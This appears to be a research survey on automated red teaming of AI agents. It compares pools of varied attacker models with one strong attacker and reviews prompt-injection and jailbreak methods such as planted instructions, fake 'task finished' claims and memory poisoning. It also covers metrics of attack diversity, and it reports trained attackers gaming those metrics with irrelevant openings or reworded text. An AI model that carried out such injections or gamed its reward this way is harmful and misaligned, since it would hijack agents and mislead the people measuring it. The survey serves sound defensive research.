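# When a Varied Pool of Automated Red-Team Agents Finds More Failures Than One Strong Attacker

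## Automated red teaming and the choice between a pool and one strong attacker

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. For AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods" to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. In automated red teaming, a language model works from instructions, usually with some tools, to search for inputs that make another AI system misbehave.

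*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early example from DeepMind, used one language model to write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, so that developers could find such failures before release. Half a million questions from an attacker with no special training drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with offensive replies as the reward, drew them more than 40% of the time, but it kept repeating a kind of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

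By late 2026 the attackers are far stronger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a single attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much compute as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind instead used sixteen cooperating agents to attack each test scenario. Other developers can choose from a growing range of red-teaming services, and *GreyZone* (2026) lists examples such as Promptfoo and PyRIT.

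Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from a large public competition among human red-teamers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But their own agents succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, in 34 of 100 scenarios, with the defences outside the model switched off. Since there are still failures to find, a developer with a limited testing budget has to choose between spending it all on the strongest attacker available and spreading it over several attackers that work differently.

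### What an automated attacker does

GPT-Red is an example of the loop. The attacker receives a goal, such as making an office assistant leak private data, and a place where it may write, such as one search result or one file. It drafts an attack and sends it through a tool to the system under test. The tool returns a record of what that system did, along with feedback from other models that grade the attempt. The attacker revises the draft and tries again until it judges the attack good enough or time runs out, then submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by editing something a real adversary could not reach. The attack is scored only on a new trial of the final version.

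Much of the attacker's success comes from feedback. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, gave an attacker 15 attempts per scenario on three scenarios. It succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies to them, and in none of 36 when it could not. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that an attacker succeeds more often when it refines one attack over many queries than when it spends the same number of queries on independent tries.

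Nearly every such system has three roles. The *attacker* is the red-team agent, a model together with its prompts and tools. The *target* is the system under test, which many papers call the defender or the victim. It is often more than a bare model. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), for example, treats it as a model plus its harness, the software that gives the model tools and a workspace. The *judge* decides whether an attack worked. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) writes the attacker's prompt as $p$, the target as $\mathcal{M}$, its response as $\mathcal{M}(p)$, and the judge as $\mathcal{R}$, which scores the response in light of the prompt.

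Judges vary a good deal. Kurakin and colleagues use a fixed rule that checks whether the target called one particular tool with almost exactly the right arguments. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) allows a rule, a language model or a small classifier, depending on the target. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses three models from different developers as judges and counts a success only when at least two agree. A lenient judge accepts false reports, meaning reported failures that are not real, and a strict one discards real failures. Perez and colleagues warned of both. Combining several attackers does not solve this problem, because it also combines their false reports.

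A *run* is one complete search by one attacker within a fixed budget. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attacker makes the target fail, and the two versions can differ enormously. The 3.7% reported by Perez and colleagues is a share of single questions. Wallace and colleagues count a task as a success if at least one attack on it works, so their rate rises with more tries. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the budget. In the DeepMind experiment, the same attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 34% at the full budget of 320.

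### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most experiments on AI targets concern two classes of attack. *Prompt injection* exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted source, such as the application's designer. In the indirect form, the adversary plants instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and an AI agent that reads the text acts on them. In the direct form, the user types the instructions into the conversation. In August 2026, prompt injection topped the list of security risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, for the third year in a row (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

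A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce, such as its refusal to help with a crime. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who the adversary is, the user in a jailbreak and a third party in a prompt injection. This distinction is clear but leaves out direct injection, which NIST and Wallace and colleagues both include.

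### The question, stated exactly

Fix a target and a budget $B$. Let $S^*(B)$ be the set of distinct failures that the strongest attacker finds with the whole budget. Let $S_i(b_i)$ be the set that attacker $i$ finds with a share $b_i$, where the shares add up to $B$. A *pool* of $k$ attackers, meaning several attackers whose findings the tester combines, beats the strongest attacker if, on average,

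$$|S_1(b_1)\cup\dots\cup S_k(b_k)| > |S^*(B)|.$$

Each distinct failure counts once, no matter how many attacks trigger it. The tester chooses the level at which to distinguish failures, such as technique or root cause. The pool may include the strongest attacker.

Comparing a pool with a single attacker tells us little unless both have the same budget, since an extra attacker with its own trials can only add to the failures found. Jain and colleagues ran three attacker models against each of three targets. Against each target, the three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also used three times as many trials, 315 against 105. The best single attacker had 15, 16 and 24 successes against the three targets, and the pool had 25, 30 and 53. At the same rate, the single attacker would have had 45, 48 and 72 successes in 315 trials,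 so at equal budgets these figures, if anything, favour the single attacker.

That conclusion is also premature. The study removed only exact duplicates, and the pool's totals equal the number of successful trials, so no two successful inputs were identical. The count therefore cannot show whether the best attacker, given more trials, would have found new weaknesses or just reworded its earlier attacks.

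*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) does compare equal numbers of runs. Fairly cheap language models read the code of eight open-source projects to search for 95 known security flaws. Four runs of the best model found 65 flaws, while one run from each of the four leading models found 68 on average. The gain is small, and the team labels the comparison exploratory. The choice could also depend on whether a tester budgets by runs or by dollars, since twelve runs split across three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four runs cost $128.

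The "strongest" attacker usually means the one with the highest attack success rate. By that standard, the reinforcement-learning attacker of 2022 was the strongest of its day, although most of its questions were variations on one idea. A fair test compares the pool with the single attacker that finds the most distinct failures when given the whole budget.

A pool may not find more failures than one strong attacker. In the DeepMind team's main comparison, three weaker Gemini models each attacked Gemini 4 Argon, with 150 queries per scenario, and none of them broke it in any of the 100 scenarios. Pooling their results would therefore yield no successful attacks, however different the models were, while Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios when it attacked a copy of itself.

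### How attackers can differ

Attackers differ most visibly in their base model. Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from three different developers. Attackers can also share a base model and differ in training. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues compare it mainly with the ordinary GPT-5.5. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) similarly compares the open model Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning, on a small scale.

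Prompts are an easier way to create differences. The DeepMind system divides its sixteen agents into eight teams of two and gives each team a strategy in plain language, which the agents may depart from. Tools and harnesses also matter. In an open competition that Jain and colleagues ran, 21 submitted attacker harnesses all used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, yet their attack success rates spanned 23.3 percentage points. This shows that the software around a model can make it a good attacker or a poor one, though it doesn't prove that the harnesses found different failures.

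The smallest difference between two attackers is the random seed. A language model samples its output, so two runs of an identical attacker diverge. Simecek and colleagues ran each model four times under the same conditions. In 62% of the cases where a model found a given flaw at least once, it also missed that flaw at least once. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports similar partial overlap between repeated runs, and none of its 24 model configurations found everything. Repeating the strongest attacker therefore adds some variety, so a pool has to beat repeated runs of that attacker, which is harder than beating a single run.

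### How a pool can work

In the simplest arrangement, the attackers work separately in parallel, and the tester merges their findings at the end. Jain and colleagues and Simecek and colleagues each obtained their combined results this way. The attackers may use their budgets on the same failure, but they cannot influence each other towards the same ideas.

In a relay, one attacker hands its unfinished work to another, in the hope that a different model can easily improve a near miss that the first could not. The DeepMind swarm comes close to this, because every agent can see all the other agents' best candidates on a shared leaderboard and build on them. Agents also post notes for their teammates and can read summaries of the other teams' notes.

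The same swarm saves strategies that have worked in a shared database for later searches to use. Kurakin and colleagues tested the database's effect with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and 150 queries per scenario. When the database stayed empty, the target resisted the strongest attacker in 35% of scenarios. When the system added new strategies as it succeeded, that rate fell to 5%. For a weaker attacker, it fell from 91% to 61%.

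These large effects come from memory and are not evidence for mixing different attackers, because all the agents in a swarm run the same model. The search also stops as soon as one agent succeeds, so the experiment does not measure how many different weaknesses such a pool would find. Sharing may even reduce that number. The team noticed that agents running the strongest model consulted the leaderboard more often and converged sooner on promising strategies, which helps break one scenario quickly but presumably makes it harder to find several separate weaknesses.

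### Variety between attackers and within one

A single attacker can also produce varied attacks. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI set out to build such an attacker because reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker repeat nearly the same successful attack. Their system first generates many different goals. It then trains the attacker to pursue them over several steps, with extra reward for attacks whose style or tactics differ from its own earlier ones. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues say they want GPT-Red to be varied enough that developers can train against it without needing many specialised attackers.

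An attacker that uses many techniques may still add little to a pool. If two attackers use the same twenty techniques, the second adds little beyond what a repeat run of the first would add. But if two attackers know only one trick each, and the tricks are different, the pair can find twice what either finds alone. A high diversity score for one attacker's output therefore doesn't show whether that attacker is worth adding to a pool. The tester also has to compare its findings with those of the other attackers.

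### Why the answer matters

One use of red teaming is to find failures before release. One confirmed example of a failure is enough to start a repair, and the hundredth adds little, but a failure that no attacker found remains in the released product. The number of distinct failures found is therefore nearly all that matters for this purpose.

The other use is to produce attacks for training a model to resist them. OpenAI used GPT-Red this way for GPT-5.6, as well as to measure progress. A narrow attacker's high success rate can be misleading here, because its attacks may make worse training data. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at three universities in Canada, China and Sweden, who aimed two published attack tools at the same small model across 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132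 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The most effective of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 of 40.

Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team chose them because simple attacks already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it reuses it on task after task, so many of the 7,132 attacks were probably rewordings of a few. If they are right, both the success rate and the number of working attacks ranked the two tools in the wrong order for building a defence.

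## What counts as a distinct failure, and how variety is measured

PISmith's 7,132 working attacks count as 7,132 findings if a tester counts each text separately, but perhaps only a handful if the tester groups them by the trick they use. A pool can beat a single attacker on one of these counts and lose on the other, so the tester has to choose what to count before comparing them.

### Four levels at which two findings can match

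Two findings can match in *wording*, the text the attacker wrote, or in *technique*, the way the text gets the target to misbehave, such as a false claim that the user's task is already finished. They can also match in the *rule broken or harm done*, such as a leaked password, or in *root cause*, the flaw that a single repair would remove.

A finding that repeats an earlier one at one level may still be new at another, as these made-up pairs show.

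| Two findings | Wording | Technique | Harm | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages share no words, but both pretend the user's task is finished. One then asks for a money transfer, the other for a confidential report. | Different | Same | Different | Probably the same |
| One message pretends the task is finished. The other disguises the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list. Both ask for the same transfer. | Different | Different | Same | Unclear |
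| The same message works in an email and in a calendar entry. The model obeys text in emails, while a software bug passes calendar entries to the model as the user's own words. | Same | Same | Same | Different |

In *PIPETTE*, the study whose results Zorz reported, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted both the pretence of a finished task and the disguised to-do item from successful prompt injections. They also point out that one message can combine several techniques, so a tester can't always assign each finding to a single category.

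Techniques and harms don't match one to one, so the number of distinct failures depends on which the tester counts. Suppose a strong attacker uses two techniques to cause eight kinds of harm, and a pool uses six techniques to cause three. The pool finds more distinct failures if the tester counts techniques, but fewer if the tester counts harms. A developer who plans to retrain the model would presumably prefer the pool's findings. One deciding whether to let the agent make payments may learn more from the strong attacker's longer list of harms.

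Root cause is the level that matters most for repairs, and in ordinary software developers can often find it. The 95 known flaws in HoF-Bench are roughly root causes, since each is a weakness in a program's code that its developers can fix. A language model has no such line of code to correct. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) write in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that the mechanisms behind jailbreaks "remain poorly understood". Jailbreaks that look nothing alike might suppress the same internal signal, in which case one repair could stop them all.

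One practical way to test whether two attacks exploit the same flaw is to train the model against one and see whether the other still works. If the other also stops working, the two may have shared a flaw, or the training may have made the model refuse more requests of all kinds. Because of this ambiguity, testers mostly use attack technique as a stand-in for root cause.

An attacker can vary its steps without finding different flaws. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared four models, each of which attacked the same vulnerable computer system 100 times. It found 98 different sequences of steps in GPT-4o-mini's runs and only 28 in Claude's, though 32 of Claude's runs ended in the same service error, which lowers its count. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 56 times, using a different sequence each time, and Claude succeeded 61 times, mostly using a few very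 similar sequences. The 98 sequences are therefore weak evidence of how many weaknesses GPT-4o-mini found.

### Comparing the texts

The oldest of the common measures works on wording alone. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU, which dates from *Texygen* (2018), a test platform for text generators, applies BLEU within a single set. It takes each text $t$ in a set $V$, uses all the others as references, and averages the results:

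$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t\in V}\text{BLEU}\big(t,\;V\setminus\{t\}\big).$$

A high Self-BLEU means repetition, so testers often report 1 minus Self-BLEU as a diversity score. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses this as its main measure, for consistency with earlier red-teaming work. Two messages with no words in common get the highest possible diversity score, even if both make the same false claim that the user's task is finished.

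Self-BLEU also rises with the size of the set, because each added text gives the others one more chance of a match. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the usual correction, which is to compare random subsets of equal size drawn from each set. Without it, a pool's large collection will look more repetitive than it is when compared with a single attacker's smaller one.

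Mean pairwise embedding distance goes a little beyond wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For $n$ attacks with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the measure is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\big).$$

A close paraphrase has nearly the same vector as the original, so it adds little distance. But the vector also reflects the text's subject, and He and colleagues note that details such as email addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison. One trick applied to a bank transfer and to a calendar may therefore look like two. Comparing only attacks with the same goal removes some of this effect. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses this comparison and divides the result by the untrained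 attacker's value to get a ratio called Attack Diversity Retention.

Beutel and colleagues tried to separate style from other kinds of variety by reporting two scores. For prompt injection, one of their trained attackers scored 0.21 on attack diversity and 0.56 on attack style diversity. They also printed sample attacks for readers to compare, because they found diversity hard to measure.

Neither text measure tracks success very closely. *OpenRT* (2026) scored many published attack methods for diversity. Mousetrap had a low score of 0.174 but succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, while the high-diversity TreeAttack succeeded only 11% of the time. Rainbow Teaming, which was introduced as a way to generate diverse prompts, scored below 0.001 because in these tests it produced almost identical prompts for different requests. A diversity score therefore describes a particular set of outputs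 and may not apply to another implementation of the same method.

### How an attacker games a text measure

These measures cause more problems when a developer uses them to train an attacker. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it when the target carries out the planted instruction. The attacker gets almost no reward against strong targets at first, so the team trained it on an easy target and a hard one together, which let it reuse tricks it had learned on the easy one against the hard one. The trained attacker succeeded against GPT-4o on 98% of test cases.

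The trained model also tended to settle on one pattern for every goal. In one case it put the same sentences before and after the attacker's request. The team remarks that a tester could then discard the model and reuse those sentences as a template.

Wen and colleagues added a reward for attacks that differed from one another. They tried several versions of this reward and scored the similarity of the resulting attacks in several ways, with lower scores meaning more variety.

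| Extra reward for low similarity in | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a language model | Attack success rate (share of test cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| BLEU and embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the attackers still used the same strategy, even though the rewards had worked very well by these figures. The attacker rewarded for low BLEU had changed capitalization and swapped words. The one rewarded for distant embeddings had opened each message with an irrelevant question and then made its usual attack.

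One would expect this from the incentives. Part of each message makes the attack work, and the rest can change freely. An attacker rewarded separately for success and for different text keeps the working part and varies the rest, so the success rate hardly falls.

GPT-4o-mini, the language model used to judge similarity, rated the attacks with irrelevant opening questions as almost completely different from one another. A tester therefore can't solve the problem just by replacing a similarity formula with a language model.

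Training RL-Hammer again from a different random seed could lead it to a different strategy, so several separately trained copies might cover more techniques than one copy trained with a diversity reward. The evidence is a few examples rather than a count, but it suggests an easy way to build a pool.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) encourages variety in another way. It is designed for strong defences that block nearly every early attempt. Against these, ordinary reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on the first few successes, and the attacker stops exploring before it finds anything that works broadly. PISmith therefore rewards the attacker for entropy, meaning unpredictability in its choice of each next word or word fragment. The bonus applies only when entropy drops below a cap, since a constant bonus would push the attacker into gibberish. PISmith also gives extra weight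 to rare successes so that the many failures do not outweigh them.

Both the entropy bonus and the extra weight shrink as the average success rate rises towards a set threshold, so once the attacker has a trick that works, it has little incentive to look for a second. That is sensible for Yin and colleagues, who wanted to find out whether defences could be broken at all. Unpredictable word choice also doesn't guarantee different tricks, because an attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways.

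### Counting categories: entropy and the Vendi score

If the tester first sorts the findings into categories, rewording no longer helps, provided the sorting is right. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, sorts confirmed failures in three separate ways: by consequence, by injection method and by the place where the attacker planted the text. It then calculates an entropy for each. If a share $p_k$ of the failures falls into category $k$, and there are $K$ categories, the normalised entropy is

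$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K}.$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when all failures fall into one category and 1 when they are spread evenly across the categories. It measures the variety of harms if failures are categorized by consequence, and the variety of techniques if they are categorized by injection method. *ASPIRE* also reports the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories.

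Both numbers measure how evenly failures are spread across categories, not how many categories an attacker covers. An attacker that finds one failure in each of ten categories has a normalised entropy of 1. If it then finds 90 more failures in one of those categories, its entropy falls to 0.22 and its Gini-Simpson index falls from 1 to 0.17, although it still covers all ten. Ranking attackers by entropy would penalise it for finding more failures. The choice of $K$ also matters, because if $K$ includes only the categories in which an attacker found something, an attacker that finds equal numbers of failures in just two categories gets a perfect score.

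The Vendi score avoids fixed categories. *The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows the idea from ecology, where researchers convert the entropy of a population into an effective number of species. The tester chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones, and fills an $n\times n$ matrix with the similarities between all $n$ attacks. Dividing the matrix by $n$ gives eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ that add up to 1, so one can treat them as shares and calculate their entropy:

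$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the result ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to $n$, when all are completely dissimilar.

For example, a pool might contain three rewordings of one trick and one unrelated attack. If an embedding model gives each pair of rewordings a similarity of 0.9, the Vendi score is about 2.2, which fits the intuition that the pool holds about two distinct attacks. The next table shows how the score for these four attacks changes with their similarities.

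| Basis of the similarity | Similarity between the rewordings | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original texts | 0.9 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.025, 0.025 | 2.18 |
| Embeddings after the attacker adds an irrelevant opening to each | 0.3 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.175, 0.175 | 3.76 |
| Same technique (1) or not (0) | 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.75 |

With irrelevant openings, the four attacks count as almost four different ones. The formula is the same in every row, so the Vendi score measures variety at whatever level the similarity function does, and an attacker that can exploit the embedding can inflate the score. When similarity means belonging to the same technique, the Vendi score is the exponential of the category entropy. It is 1.75 rather than 2 because the attacks are split unevenly between the two techniques.

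### Filling a grid of risks and techniques

A grid measures coverage more directly. The tester lists harms along one side and techniques along the other, then counts the cells that contain at least one confirmed failure, so copies of the same attack count only once.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a grid for personal assistants like OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories in files between sessions. Its 108 cells combine nine risk categories, such as stealing credentials or destroying files, with twelve attack strategies, such as overriding instructions or poisoning memory. The paper tests two stages of an attack separately. The "inject" stage succeeds if outside content gets the agent to save a malicious instruction in its own files. In the "trigger" stage, the instruction is already there, and the attack succeeds if the agent acts on it.

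*AutoRedClaw* both measures coverage and tries to increase it. Li and colleagues say that a language model generating attacks without guidance tends to return to a few familiar combinations. The system therefore records how many successes each combination has produced and keeps a summary of recurring settings and phrasings. It then prompts the generator to favour neglected combinations and avoid the familiar patterns. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system filled more than 95 cells in the trigger stage and more than 65 in the inject stage.

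The grid records harms more reliably than techniques. The system confirms the harm by checking the result of an attack, such as whether a file has disappeared. But it takes the technique from the strategy the generator was given before writing the attack, which may not be the technique that worked. If an attack meant to poison memory succeeded through an ordinary override in the same text, it would still fill the memory cell. The number of filled cells is therefore probably closer to the number of things the generator tried successfully than to the number of separate weaknesses.

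Even researchers who try to describe attacks carefully may count one several times, because the same attack can go by different names. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers. It found 6,366 mentions, which it reduced to 2,521 distinct groups by merging duplicates and aliases. GCG, a well-known attack that searches for character strings that get past a model's safety training, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers.

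The team then drew a grid of four attack targets by six techniques, defining each technique by the layer of defence it gets around, and placed three widely used benchmarks on the grid. HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, covered four cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection, both covered the same two other cells. Together, the three benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. None covered attacks that aim to disrupt a service, for example by running up its costs.

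But the same benchmarks score about 80% if each cell is weighted by the number of attack types the researchers listed in it, because the six cells include the most studied ones. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because they consider research attention a poor guide to danger. That is a fair argument, but equal weighting is also a choice, and it counts a cell with one known attack type as much as a cell with 125. A pool that fills two more cells might have found two important new weaknesses or two unimportant ones.

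The labels are uncertain. Two people who classified the same 115 attacks chose the same cell 86.1% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had sorted, their labels matched on the targeted harm in 94.5% of cases but on the exact cell in only 80.5%, with most of the mismatches in technique. These errors tend to exaggerate variety, since ten rewordings of one attack could end up in three cells if the labeller misplaces two of them.

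Clear rules help place borderline attacks in this grid. An attack counts as a bypass of safety training if it makes the model *write* something harmful, and as hijacking the system if it needs the model to *do* something. GCG is a search method, but it is classified by the text it produces, which disguises a request from input filters. These rules are sensible, but different ones could give a different number of distinct failures from the same findings.

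### Does variety of technique make better training data?

All of these measures describe attacks. The experiment in which He and colleagues trained defences on PISmith's and RL-Hammer's attacks gives some evidence about which kind of variety matters.

PISmith and RL-Hammer each ran against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each practice task paired a user's goal with an adversary's goal, and each tool's collection included every injection that worked during the 250 training steps. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on about twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer and collected two-thirds more attacks. The results were much closer on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith succeeded on 27.32% of tasks and collected 1,783 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 25.18% and collected 1,671.

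The team then trained a separate copy of each model on each collection, using two methods. In supervised training, the copy learned to repeat the actions that the original model had taken when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, the copy chose its own actions and received a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the adversary's.

Finally, the team tried three attack methods that weren't used in the copies' training. One used ready-made text that imitates the formatting of a chat. The other two rewrote their attacks over about 250 attempts per task, one using a branching search and the other a genetic algorithm. The table gives the best method's success rate across 40 tasks. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the team's own attacker.

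| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence by eight tasks for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, but by only one or two tasks for the Llama model. For Qwen3-4B with supervised training, it produced the stronger defence by one task. Even the eight-task gap could be due to chance. If the two defences were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten, according to a rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent.

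Because of how the team selected the 40 tasks, the rates also cover only known weak spots. A low rate can simply mean that the agent gives up easily, whether the task is the user's or the attacker's. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model finished only 15.46% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40.21%.

Still, PISmith's large advantage in numbers on Qwen3-4B brought at best a tiny benefit. To check whether repetition was the reason, He and colleagues needed a measure of technique that rewording would not affect.

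### PIPETTE's dictionary of techniques

They adapted a method from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026), which argues that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills. Its pipeline extracted 16,901 skill descriptions from attacks in 32 papers and compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills. Combinations of five to seven of these were usually enough to account for a skill in a later attack. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* also found that the dictionary's ability to explain new attacks rose as it took in more of them, then levelled off. If prompt injection is similar, there are far fewer techniques than attacks, and a pool's early findings will contain most of them.

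PIPETTE builds its dictionary from successful injections as follows.

1. A small language model reads each injection and writes one or more records. A record contains a short name for the technique, the passage that uses it, and an explanation of how the passage diverts the agent. The explanation leaves out the details of the task, such as account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. This differs from embedding the attack itself, because irrelevant questions and changes of wording should not get into the explanation.
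3. An algorithm looks for 32 basic vectors such that a combination of just a few of them comes close to each explanation. With the explanations as the columns of $X$, the basic vectors as the columns of $D$ and the amounts of each in $\Gamma$, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}.$$

4. For each basic vector, the system finds the records that best reproduce it. A language model reads them and writes a name, a description and an example. The system then merges entries that are nearly the same.

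The first term of the formula penalises a poor match, and the second penalises explanations that need many basic vectors. Allowing combinations matters because a real attack may combine a false claim that the task is finished with a request presented as a to-do item. Putting each attack in a single category would mean leaving out one of these tactics or adding a third category for the mixture.

The *Explainability Score* measures how well a dictionary covers another attack. The system extracts the attack's explanations, finds the five dictionary entries that contribute most to reproducing them, and gives these entries to a larger language model for grading. The grader splits the attack's technique into components, marks each as critical or not, and looks for a match in the entries. Critical components count double. The result is a rating from 1 to 5, which the system rescales to between 0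 and 1. A reworded version of a technique already in the dictionary should score near 1, and a technique absent from it near 0.

The grader's instructions are strict about new components. If the dictionary covers two of an attack's three critical components, coverage is 67%, which earns a rating of 2. The grader then deducts a point for the missing component, so the attack gets the lowest rating, the same as an entirely new attack. This may be a good rule for a system meant to encourage exploration, but it means the score is not simply the percentage of the attack that is already familiar.

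PIPETTE-Red turns the score ($\text{ES}$) into a reward for the attacker. With $s=1$ if the attack works and $s=0$ if it fails, the *coverage reward* is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-\text{ES}).$$

A working attack with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.8. Failed attacks get nothing, so the attacker isn't rewarded for strange text that resembles no known technique but doesn't work. This reward is added to the ordinary reward for success and has half its weight.

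The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one new trick and collect the reward for it indefinitely. Each rebuild keeps the earlier records, so returning to an old trick isn't rewarded either. It adds a new record only if it scores below 0.5, which keeps copies from crowding out rarer techniques.

To test whether the two older tools were repeating themselves, He and colleagues built dictionaries at successive points in each tool's training from everything it had found so far, and measured how well these explained the unseen attacks that imitate chat formatting. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two rounds, while PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. With the Llama model, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.35 and PIPETTE-Red reached 0.77.

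The decline in PISmith's score is a reason to be cautious about the measure, because true coverage can't fall as a collection grows. The team suggests that repeated strategies dominated the fitting of the dictionary, which had room for only 32 entries. If so, the score partly reflects how uneven a collection is, much as entropy does, and PISmith may have covered more than its score implies.

PIPETTE-Red's collections also gave the strongest defence in all four settings, beating the other two tools' by three to eleven tasks. PIPETTE-Red broke more practice tasks as well, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on the Llama model. In this experiment, rewarding new techniques did not lower the attacker's success rate, and a single attacker gained variety without a pool.

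It is harder to say why the defences improved, because the tools sampled differently and their collections varied in size. PIPETTE-Red's collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. RL-Hammer generated 128 candidate attacks per step and PISmith 64, or about 32,000 and 16,000 over all of training. PISmith was clearly more efficient at breaking tasks, but RL-Hammer's extra attempts may have added variety to its collection that is unrelated to the design of the two tools.

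He and colleagues say that a lack of distinct strategies "likely" limited the older tools' value for defence, and that they have not shown it to be the sole cause. They studied only two existing tools and did not check the grader's ratings against human labels. That check would be especially useful because GPT-4o-mini had rated RL-Hammer's disguised repetitions as different attacks. PIPETTE's grader has an easier task because it works from explanations and a list of known techniques. But it also supplies PIPETTE-Red's training reward, so an attacker could earn that reward by making old techniques sound new to the grader. The results on the 40 test tasks do not depend on the grader, so they are better evidence that PIPETTE-Red found something the other two tools had missed.

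## When a different attacker adds more than another run of the best one

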